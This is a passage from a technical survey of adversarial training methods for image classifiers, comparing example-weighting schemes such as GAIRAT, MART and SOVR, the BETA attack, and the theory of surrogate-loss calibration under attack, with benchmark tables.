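The same paper reports that under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard training with a ResNet-18 fell to about 40%. It attributes this to a mismatch between the training and test attacks, and warns that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to stop all others. But standard adversarial training also uses only PGD, and its accuracy falls much less under AutoAttack.

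Yang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 and averaged three runs of each. The ARoW figures come from the 2023 version of the method and differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 | 20.86 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 | 3.23 |
| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 | 6.00 |
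| Standard adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 | 3.52 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 | 2.48 |

GAIRAT leads by almost nine points under PGD-20 but comes last under AutoAttack. TRADES is last under PGD-20 and second under AutoAttack. MART is slightly ahead of standard adversarial training under PGD-20 and two points behind it under AutoAttack.

Yang and colleagues ran these experiments for their paper presenting ARoW, a competing method. They also chose each model's best epoch by its accuracy under PGD on the test images. If a method resists PGD better than other attacks, this could select an epoch at which its true robustness is poor.

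The separate attacks in AutoAttack help to explain the drops.

| Method | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 63.14 | 46.48 | 49.35 | 55.19 |
| MART | 56.30 | 51.87 | 51.28 | 58.59 |
| ARoW | 56.07 | 55.17 | 56.69 | 63.50 |

Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it breaks more of GAIRAT's images than APGD-CE does, a clear sign of gradient masking. Yang and colleagues diagnose gradient masking in MART too, because its accuracy drops by 4.4 points when the attack switches from cross-entropy to the logit-difference loss. The evidence for MART is weaker, since Square Attack does worse than APGD-CE on it, as it normally should. Cross-entropy is a poor guide for attacking MART, but its gradients are not useless. (MART's FAB figure must come from a different run than its overall AutoAttack figure, because the full set cannot break fewer images than one of its members.)

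### MART on other datasets and networks

A single comparison could mislead, so the table gives AutoAttack accuracy from three groups that ran the same methods. The first four rows are from Yang and colleagues, and the next two are from Wang, Liu and colleagues. The last four are from Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), who used a close variant of ResNet-18 in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

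| Dataset and network | Standard | TRADES | MART | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.98 | 54.31 | 51.84 | 46.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.30 | 49.63 | 49.61 | 41.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 28.66 | 29.07 | 29.68 | 24.19 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 47.66 | 51.06 | 49.95 | 38.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.90 | 48.10 | 48.40 | 33.35 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 48.46 | 53.40 | 51.40 | 40.30 |
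| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 19.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 |

GAIRAT scores below standard adversarial training in every row, by 3.9 to 11.6 points. MART beats standard adversarial training in seven of the ten rows and beats TRADES in three, by at most 0.7 points. The 5.3-point lead over TRADES originally reported for MART under PGD-20 does not hold in these results. The results also contradict the claim that MART is generally worse than standard adversarial training.

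MART's score also depends heavily on the training recipe. In one set of runs by Yang and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with MART and weight averaging reached 78.41% clean accuracy and 48.94% under AutoAttack, about six and two points lower than without averaging. Averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of every other method they tested by one to three points. MART's drop probably comes from combining averaging with the larger weight decay, since the main comparison kept averaging but used the smaller weight decay for MART.

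Without averaging, standard adversarial training scored 51.35%, 0.4 points above MART. Most of the two-point gap in the main comparison therefore comes from the difference in how much the two methods gained from averaging.

The training recipe also matters on the smaller network, ResNet-18. MART's clean accuracy was very low in the runs of Yang and colleagues but reached 82.28% in those of Wang, Liu and colleagues, who used an even larger weight decay and a lower learning rate. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower in their runs.

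### Which part of the loss carries the weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues also added both kinds of weight to three existing methods. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. (The GAIRAT figure is three points higher than the one above because it comes from a separate set of runs.)

| Base method | No weight | Weight from step count | Weight from probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
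| Standard adversarial training | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.10 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 50.60 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues stress that weights based on the probability margin outperform weights based on the step count in every row of the table. The comparison with the unweighted column is more useful for judging example weights in general, and only MAIL-TRADES improves on that column. Its gain over TRADES shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5 on the larger WideResNet-32-10.

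MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term, with a gentle slope, and keeps the full cross-entropy on every clean image. The version of TRADES with step counts weights the clean cross-entropy and leaves the KL term unweighted. The last row therefore compares methods that differ both in which term they weight and in how they compute the weight. The comparison still suggests that weighting an added penalty is safer than weighting the main loss.

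### The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT

The first published attack aimed at GAIRAT's weakness was a simple one by Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021). In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, they multiplied the network's logits by a constant $\alpha$ before the softmax and ran PGD on the resulting cross-entropy. The scaling changes the gradients that guide the attack but not the predicted class.

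The table compares the published accuracy under ordinary PGD-20 with the accuracy they measured at $\alpha=10$.

| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20 with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

GAIRAT loses ten points and falls below the 46.73% of standard training. Hitaj and colleagues tried scaling factors $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 and found that ordinary PGD, with $\alpha=1$, was the strongest attack against both of the other methods. More PGD steps would not have revealed GAIRAT's weakness, because even 200 small steps barely reduced its accuracy.

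Scaling up the logits can also make PGD fail, as in the earlier account of gradient masking, but there the trouble was extreme confidence. GAIRAT's network has the opposite problem, because its probabilities are too flat. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

$$\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla(z_k-z_y)$$

so each wrong class pulls the attack towards itself in proportion to its probability. Suppose the true logit is 1.0, the strongest rival's is 0.8 and the other eight are 0.5. The rival then supplies only 14% of the total weight in this sum, and the attack spends most of its effort on classes that are harder to reach. After multiplication by 10, the rival supplies 72%, and the attack concentrates on the easiest error.

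Hitaj and colleagues had not run AutoAttack on a GAIRAT model trained only on CIFAR-10, but they predicted that such a model would do badly against it. The results of the three later groups confirm this.

GAIRAT's inventors did report a good AutoAttack score, 59.64%, for a model trained with 500,000 extra images. That model used a different loss, however. It kept an unweighted cross-entropy on clean images and divided the KL penalty between two attacks:

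$$\beta\big[w\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{PGD}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{CW}}\big]$$

An easy image with $w$ near 0 still receives a full penalty, computed on an input attacked with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The weight now determines the attack instead of how much the image counts. The same network scored 59.53% without weighting, so the gain was 0.1 points.

### Weighting shrinks the margins of easy images

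To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues measured the trained networks' logit margins on every attacked CIFAR-10 training image and plotted a histogram for each method. Standard adversarial training produced two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of hard images with margins near zero. MART, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL each produced a single sharp peak near zero, although a weighted method should move the hard images' peak away from zero. These methods had increased the hard images' margins only slightly, and the easy images no longer had large margins.

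Whether a margin protects an image depends on how fast the logits can change. If $L_k$ is the maximum change in logit $k$ per unit change in the pixels, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead of the true class $y$ over class $k$ by at most $(L_k+L_y)\epsilon$. If the true class leads every other class by more than this amount, no attack within the limit can cause a misclassification.

The exact $L_k$ of a deep network is hard to compute, so Kanai and colleagues estimated it from the size of the gradient at each image. By this measure, most of the weighted methods left more images at risk than standard training did. The estimate cannot guarantee that an image is safe, because the logits may change faster nearby, but methods with more images at risk also had lower AutoAttack accuracy. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods tested, and Kanai and colleagues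 say this is why both still resisted PGD.

The next table gives each method's average margin over attacked training images at the end of training, along with its test accuracies. EWAT adds its weight to a constant of 1, so no image counts for less than it does in standard training. SOVR is the remedy that Kanai and colleagues propose.

| Method | Average logit margin | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
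| Standard adversarial training | 3.66 | 81.6 | 48.0 |
| MART | 3.46 | 78.3 | 46.9 |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 82.8 | 48.2 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 78.7 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 79.5 | 39.6 |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The two methods that let the weight of easy images fall close to zero have tiny margins and lose about ten points, while EWAT, which keeps a minimum weight on those images, loses none. This supports the explanation based on easy images, although the average margin is only a rough guide to robustness. EWAT has a much smaller average margin than standard training but the same robust accuracy, and on SVHN both MART and EWAT had larger average margins than SOVR but were less robust.

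Kanai and colleagues changed the original settings for GAIRAT and MAIL. They set GAIRAT's $\lambda$ to 3, which makes its weights more even, and MAIL's cut-off $b$ to $+0.5$ instead of $-0.5$. With that cut-off, image A in the table above would have a weight of 0.90 before rescaling instead of 0.0004. The other two groups also found that GAIRAT fails, so its failure is not specific to these settings. MAIL's failure is less certain, since MAIL-AT scored only 0.7 points below standard training in its inventors' own ResNet-18 runs.

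### SOVR: a hard switch to a different loss

Since larger weights did not enlarge the margins of hard images, Kanai and colleagues changed the loss on those images. Their method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest loss), sorts each batch by the logit margin under attack. The $M$% of images with the smallest margins receive the one-vs-the-rest loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and the others keep ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, $M=40$ and $\lambda=0.4$ worked best. This hard selection adds almost no computation because training already generates the attacked images.

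The one-vs-the-rest loss treats the network as $K$ separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

It is never smaller than cross-entropy, because the sum above equals $-z_y+\log\prod_k(1+e^{z_k})$, and expanding the product gives every term of $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ plus other positive terms.

Its main advantage appears in a simplified problem where gradient descent moves the logits of one image directly, starting from zero. Let $w$ be the weight of the loss and $t$ the training time. With cross-entropy, the logit margin $\mu$ satisfies

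$$e^{\mu}+(K-1)\mu=Kwt+1$$

so for large $t$ it is approximately $\log(Kwt)$. With the one-vs-the-rest loss, the true logit $u$ satisfies $u+e^u=wt+1$ and every wrong logit is $-u$. The margin is therefore $2u$, or approximately $2\log(wt)$.

The formulas also show why weighting has little effect on the margin here. A weight of 10 has the same effect as training ten times longer, and because the margin grows only logarithmically with training time, the weight eventually adds just $\log 10\approx2.3$ to it. With ten classes and $t=1000$, cross-entropy gives a margin of 9.2, cross-entropy with a weight of 10 gives 11.5, and the one-vs-the-rest loss with a weight of 1 gives 13.8.

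In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the one-vs-the-rest loss produced margins 1.87 times those of cross-entropy. Scaling up the logits would also enlarge the margins, but it would not make the model more robust, because the logits would then change faster as the pixels change. Kanai and colleagues report that SOVR enlarged the margins without increasing the gradients of the logits, and that it left fewer images at risk than standard training.

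The choice of images also matters. Increasing $M$ kept raising the margins on training images, but it also widened the gap between training and test robustness, and AutoAttack accuracy peaked at $M=40$. Applying the new loss to every image worked less well than switching between losses.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy. TSOVR puts the SOVR loss in place of cross-entropy on the clean images in TRADES.

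| Dataset and network | Standard | TRADES | SOVR | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6 | 49.4 | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 24.3 | 24.6 |

SOVR beats standard training in every row, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and roughly matches TRADES. Kanai and colleagues tuned $M$ and $\lambda$ and gave SOVR its own learning rate on some datasets, which may explain part of its small lead.

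SOVR's hard selection did better here than the soft weights of GAIRAT and MAIL, but SOVR also changes the loss, and no method in this comparison combined the one-vs-the-rest loss with a soft weight. Selection does not always help. When Kanai and colleagues combined TSOVR with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's parameters during training, the best value of $M$ was 100, which means no selection. That model scored 56.4%, compared with 55.6% for TRADES with the same weight perturbation.

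### Robust accuracy in 2026

All of these comparisons are several years old, and robust accuracy has since risen by much more than the accuracy differences between the losses they compared. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, whose robust accuracies at $8/255$ range from 43.21% to 70.69%. The top model dates from 2023, and the record may be higher, since these ten are only a sample. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, covers a different selection with AutoAttack accuracies between 27% and 64%.

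Making a model robust still lowers its clean accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* classify between 82% and 94% of clean images correctly, while its ordinary reference model reaches 99.44%. A substantial gap remains when the robust and ordinary models share an architecture.

The 2023 model at 70.69% uses the TRADES loss, without weights for hard examples. Its advantage came from a large network and tens of millions of training images generated by a diffusion model. Earlier leading models also combined TRADES with extra images. Yang and colleagues list two well-known methods of this kind, which reached 59.58% and 60.57% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 extra images. The slightly larger WideResNet-34-10 reached only 54.31% with TRADES and no extra images.

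Example weights have contributed much less. With the same 500,000 images, ARoW scored 60.91%, 0.3 points above the better TRADES model, and its clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher. On a ResNet-18 with a million synthetic images, its lead was 1.4 points under AutoAttack and 3.3 points on clean images. ARoW's weight can therefore still help when data is plentiful, although the strongest models do not use it.

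With extra training data, MART did better than RST under PGD-20 but worse under AutoAttack. The GAIRAT paper quotes AutoAttack accuracies of 56.29% for MART and 59.53% for RST.

More recent work changes the labels instead of the weights. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, cite an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 41% to 48% when a teacher network supplies soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. They attribute the gain to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish a car from a bird, but they also raise the score for "truck", which training with ordinary labels penalises. Late in training, the network therefore stops relying on such features and becomes less robust on test images. Soft labels reduce this penalty, and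 networks trained with them keep more of the shared features.

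## The indicator inside the attack

The weighting methods change how training uses an attacked image. The attack that produces the image also involves an indicator, since the inner maximisation in adversarial risk maximises $\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}$ over the ball. PGD usually replaces this indicator with cross-entropy, the same function that training then minimises. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the defender need different functions.

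### Why an upper bound suits only the defender

An upper bound on the 0-1 loss helps the defender, because lowering the bound limits the error rate, but an attacker can raise it without causing an error. To guarantee an error, the attacker would need a positive lower bound on the loss, since the 0-1 loss is positive only at errors.

Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possible outputs of a network. The table shows them for ten classes.

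| Output | True class | Wrong classes | Prediction | Cross-entropy | $1-p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.101 | one at 0.099, eight at 0.100 | right | 2.29 | 0.899 |
| B | 0.499 | one at 0.501, eight at 0 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.501 |

If both outputs occur in the ball, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which is harmless, over B, which is an error.

According to the paper, the surrogate can be arbitrarily large at a harmless point, but for cross-entropy this requires the number of classes to grow without bound. A correct prediction has $p_y\ge 1/K$, so its cross-entropy is at most $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. A point with a higher loss is misclassified, and one with a loss below $\log 2\approx0.69$ is classified correctly. Losses in between are ambiguous. With two classes there are no such losses, so maximising cross-entropy is the right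 goal.

The ambiguity arises because an attack that maximises cross-entropy also maximises the soft margin $s(x)$ (from the section on $1-p_y$), which pools the scores of all the wrong classes. The soft margin can therefore be large even when no wrong class is ahead, as in output A, where $s=2.19$. The gap between $s$ and the best wrong class's lead can be as large as 2.2. In their attack on GAIRAT, Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 before the softmax, which reduces this maximum to 0.22 on the original scale.

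Robey and colleagues also give a classifier for which the attack fails. It has two inputs and three classes, with logits $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The image is at $(0,-1)$, class 1 is correct, and the attacker can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the logits are $(0.2,\,0,\,0)$ and the prediction is still correct. A diagonal move to $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives logits $(0.43,\,-0.57,\,0.57)$ and changes the prediction to class 3, but cross-entropy is only 0.92 there, compared with 0.97 at $(0,-0.2)$.

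This example depends on the shape of the ball. If the attacker could change each input separately by up to 0.8, as with the usual pixel limit, cross-entropy would be highest at a corner where the prediction is wrong. But the general problem remains, since even a linear classifier with a single input can produce output A at one end of the allowed range and almost exactly output B at the other.

### Replacing cross-entropy with $1-p_y$ in the attack

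Since $1-p_y$ looks more like the error indicator than cross-entropy does, it might seem a better objective for the attacker. But it also prefers A to B, and it always ranks points in the same order as cross-entropy because both fall as $p_y$ rises. Their gradients with respect to the pixels are also closely related:

$$\nabla_x(1-p_y)=p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y)$$

The factor $p_y$ is positive, so the two gradients point in the same direction everywhere. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so from the same starting point it takes the same steps with either loss.

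The factor matters only in training, where it changes each image's share of the summed gradient.

Numerical rounding is an exception. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers below about $10^{-45}$ become zero, so the gradient of $1-p_y$ can vanish while that of cross-entropy stays nonzero. This happens when $p_y$ is extremely small, and by then the attack has already succeeded. When $p_y$ is almost 1, both gradients shrink towards zero, so $1-p_y$ doesn't fix the gradient masking that affects cross-entropy.

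*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack that uses $-p_y$ in the early steps of some restarts, so those steps are ordinary cross-entropy steps. The later steps maximise the margin $\max_{k\neq y}p_k-p_y$, which gives a different direction from cross-entropy. This margin is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, and it ranks B above A. Xie and colleagues report that the attack beat other single attacks on leading robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

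### An exact objective for the attacker

Robey and colleagues use logits instead. For each wrong class $j$, let

$$M_j(x')=z_j(x')-z_y(x')$$

The attacker maximises $M_j(x')$ over the ball for each of the $K-1$ wrong classes and keeps the point with the largest result. This solves the original problem exactly, and the proof has two cases:

- If the largest value is positive, some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class at that point. The prediction is wrong, and the indicator has reached its maximum of 1.
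- If the largest value is negative, the true class has the highest logit at every point of the ball. No adversarial example exists, the indicator is 0 everywhere, and every point is an equally good answer.

When the largest difference is exactly zero, whether the attack succeeds depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Robey and colleagues count a tie as a failed attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same difference to decide whether an attack has succeeded, but counts a tie as a success.

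The method works because the largest difference is positive exactly when the point is misclassified, so a point that maximises the difference also maximises the indicator. The difference is not a lower bound on the 0-1 loss, since it can exceed 1.

Solving a separate problem for each class can also find attacks that a greedy attack misses. Mianjy and Arora gave an example in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), with logits $(2x_1,\,x_1,\,10x_2)$ and an image at $(1,0)$, where class 1 is correct. The logits are 2, 1 and 0, so a greedy attack targets class 2, the most likely wrong class. But class 2's logit can't exceed class 1's within the allowed distance of 0.3. Class 3 has the lowest logit, but moving $x_2$ to 0.3 raises it to 3 and changes the prediction.

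In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues had already proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at a different wrong class on each restart. They tested it on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did. On the published TRADES model, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 53.07%, almost the same as the 53.08% that AutoAttack later gave.

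Gowal and colleagues prove that their attack finds the best perturbation, but only for linear models and convex sets of allowed inputs. Robey and colleagues' result holds for any classifier but assumes that the attacker finds the global maximum. Gradient ascent on a deep network may stop at a lower local maximum, so neither result guarantees that the attack succeeds in practice.

An exact objective can still be harder to maximize than an inexact one. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the logit margin was the most reliable single loss for PGD on average, but cross-entropy did better on some models. Switching between the two within an attack lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points compared with using a single loss.

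### The BETA attack

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. For each image it does the following:

1. It chooses a random starting point in the ball for every wrong class.
2. It raises each class's $M_j$ with a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, projecting the point back into the ball after every step.
3. It compares the final values of $M_j$ and keeps the perturbation with the largest one.

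CIFAR-10 requires nine attacks per image, so ten-step BETA computes 90 gradients where ten-step PGD computes ten. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, BETA would need 999 attacks per image. Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the few wrong classes with the highest logits, but this gives up the exact solution. In Mianjy and Arora's example, this selection could exclude the only wrong class whose logit can exceed the true class's.

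BETA was nearly as effective as AutoAttack at testing existing models. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps, without restarts, on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Its robust accuracies were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. For the strongest model, BETA gave 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%.

The version of AutoAttack in this comparison includes a targeted form of APGD that, like BETA, aims at individual wrong classes. Run alone for 30 steps, that attack matched BETA on one model and was slightly stronger on the other eight. Much of BETA's strength therefore probably comes from trying each class separately, which AutoAttack already did.

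### Training against BETA

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) finds a perturbation with BETA and then takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the perturbed image. Cross-entropy remains in the outer minimisation, where its upper bound is useful. Because the attacker maximises a logit difference while the defender minimises cross-entropy, the game is no longer zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not necessarily the other's loss. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also separates the objectives, training an attacking and a defending language model on different rewards.

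Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method. The three existing methods used ten-step attacks in training. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest validation performance.

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
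| MART | 78.80 | 49.08 | 41.12 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02 | 44.02 | 43.22 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT was no more robust than standard adversarial training, although its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. The 20-step version had the highest robust accuracy in the table but computed 180 attack gradients per image, 18 times as many as standard adversarial training. The theoretical flaw in the cross-entropy attack therefore seems to reduce robustness only a little if training stops at the best checkpoint.

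The clearest benefit is a reduction in robust overfitting. Under ten-step PGD, the existing methods lost between 5.5 and 8.0 points from their best checkpoint to their last, while BETA-AT lost at most 1.3. Robey and colleagues conclude that using the wrong surrogate in the attack causes robust overfitting.

The size of this benefit depends on the attack used for evaluation. Standard training lost 6.8 points under ten-step PGD, 3.4 under BETA and only 1.7 under APGD. Its last checkpoint also scored higher under APGD than under ten-step PGD, which is odd because APGD should be the stronger attack. Ten-step BETA-AT lost less than 0.3 points under each attack, so the benefit appears under all three.

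The cause is less certain, because BETA-AT changes the attack's loss but also makes nine attempts per image and uses a different optimiser. Training with the logit margin in a single PGD attack, and separately with nine cross-entropy attacks, would help distinguish these effects. Other explanations of robust overfitting, such as the model losing features shared between classes, don't involve the attack's surrogate loss.

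### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora used an approach that takes less computation. For two classes, let $m$ be the logit margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Ordinary cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Their attack instead maximises the "reflected" loss $-\log(1+e^{m})$, which never exceeds the 0-1 loss.

This lower bound is always negative, so it never proves that a point is an error. With two classes, it has the same maximisers and gradient direction as cross-entropy, and only the size of the gradient differs. On a confidently correct image, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, but the reflected one doesn't.

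Their tests on handwritten zeros and ones fit this account. Against an ordinarily trained network, one-step FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient, caused 23.6% error with either loss. PGD with a Euclidean limit and steps proportional to the gradient caused 0.3% error with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss.

Mianjy and Arora also used the reflected loss to prove that PGD finds a nearly optimal attack on certain two-layer networks, provided that some perturbation makes the network wrong by a sufficient margin. Robey and colleagues' result does not guarantee that the search finds a nearly optimal attack.

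With more than two classes, the reflected loss can favour different perturbations than cross-entropy does. In a toy problem with three classes, Mianjy and Arora ranked a fine grid of perturbations by each loss, and many more of the reflected loss's top-ranked perturbations changed the prediction. This case was especially hard for cross-entropy because they limited the perturbation size to 0.7078, barely above the 0.7071 needed to reach the decision boundary.

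On CIFAR-10, they used the greedy version, which targets the most likely wrong class. Training with 16 attack steps at 8/255 gave 48.79% robust accuracy, compared with 48.92% for standard PGD. This agrees with BETA-AT's modest results at the best checkpoint. The result is little evidence about robust overfitting, because training lasted only 20 epochs, and in Robey and colleagues' runs robust accuracy began to decline after epoch 100.

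### The discarded perturbations

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis released online in 2025, restates the BETA results and discusses the computation required more directly. BETA-AT computes a perturbation for every wrong class but trains on only one, even if others are nearly as damaging. Robey treats the extra computation as a tradeoff for reducing robust overfitting, and leaves open how quickly BETA converges and how much data BETA-AT needs.

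The original paper suggests replacing this hard selection with soft weights. Training would use all nine perturbations, giving the loss at perturbation $x'_j$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{\mu M_j(x'_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq y}e^{\mu M_k(x'_k)}}$$

where a larger $\mu$ puts more weight on the most damaging perturbation. Two equally damaging perturbations would then count equally.

Robey and colleagues derive these weights from a smoothed maximum. This is an upper bound on the largest logit difference and can exceed it by up to $\log(K-1)/\mu$, but they describe it as a lower bound. The error doesn't affect the attacks, because each one still maximises its own $M_j$, but it removes the stated justification for the weights. The paper reports no experiments with this version, so whether the other eight perturbations would improve training is untested.

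## When minimising a surrogate also minimises adversarial 0-1 risk

In ordinary classification, minimising most common surrogate losses also minimises 0-1 risk, given unlimited data and a network able to represent any function. Under attack, minimising the worst-case surrogate loss can fail to minimise adversarial risk for cross-entropy and for $1-p_y$, even if training also finds the worst point in every ball. The data on which these losses fail are unusual.

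Most of the theory concerns two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The network's score $f(x)$ is the positive class's logit minus the negative class's, and the prediction is positive when $f(x)>0$. The logit margin is $yf(x)$, and a surrogate is a decreasing function $\phi$ of this margin. Cross-entropy is $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, and $1-p_y$ is $\phi(t)=1/(1+e^{t})$, known as the sigmoid loss.

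### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has 0-1 risk that approaches its lowest possible value. The definition uses sequences because there may be no classifier that reaches the minimum. Cross-entropy, for example, reaches zero only at an infinite score.

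Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. If the label there is positive with probability $\eta$, a score of $t$ has the expected loss

$$C_\phi(\eta,t)=\eta\,\phi(t)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-t)$$

and scores that bring this to its minimum must also give the more probable label. At $\eta=0.7$, cross-entropy is lowest at $t=\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, which is positive, as it should be.

In ordinary classification, the two properties are equivalent. If the classifier can be any function, we can choose its score at each input separately, so minimising the average means minimising $C_\phi$ at every input. A convex loss is therefore consistent exactly when its slope at zero is negative.

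An attacker removes this independence. The score at one point now affects the loss of every example whose ball contains that point, so a change that lowers the loss on one example may raise it on its neighbours. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it may no longer be sufficient.

### Linear models and a correction

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) began this line of work with *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, which they later rewrote as a corrigendum. They studied linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1, against attacks of Euclidean length up to $\gamma$. The worst attack lowers the logit margin by $\gamma$, so the adversarial 0-1 loss is $\mathbf{1}\{yf(x)\le\gamma\}$.

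A score between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ therefore counts as an error whichever label is correct. When both labels are equally likely at some input, moving the score outside this band lowers the error rate from 1 to 1/2. But for a convex loss, $\phi(t)+\phi(-t)$ is lowest at $t=0$, in the middle of the band, so no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Bao and colleagues proved that a bounded decreasing loss that meets a technical condition is calibrated exactly when $\phi(\gamma)+\phi(-\gamma)$ exceeds $\phi(t)+\phi(-t)$ for all $t$ between $\gamma$ and 1.

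In a small simulation with $\gamma=0.1$, the best linear classifier under the convex hinge loss, $\max(0,1-t)$, left 10.4% of the points close enough to the boundary for the attacker to flip. With a calibrated version of the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side, the figure was 1.2%.

The original paper also stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, showed that this is false. They proved that, for linear models, no continuous function of the logit margin is consistent on every distribution. The corrigendum withdrew the claim and corrected the definition of calibration, but most of the calibration results still held with small changes.

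One of their simulations shows what goes wrong. Points lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and $\gamma$ is about 0.71. Points in the right half are positive and those in the lower left quarter are negative. Points in the upper left quarter are negative with probability 3/4. The best robust classifier has its weight vector at 45 degrees. It classifies the upper right and lower left quarters correctly even under perturbation, but every point in the other two quarters counts as an adversarial error, so its adversarial risk is 50%.

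The hinge, ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses all put the weight vector at about 8 degrees instead, where the adversarial risk is about 52.6%. The ramp and sigmoid versions did no better than the others, although they were calibrated. The attacker can flip every point in the two lost quarters, so those points no longer affect which weight vector is best under the 0-1 loss, but the surrogates still count them. On this circle the hinge loss is a straight line, so its best weight vector is the average direction of $yx$, to which all four quarters contribute. The resulting error is small, but more data would not remove it.

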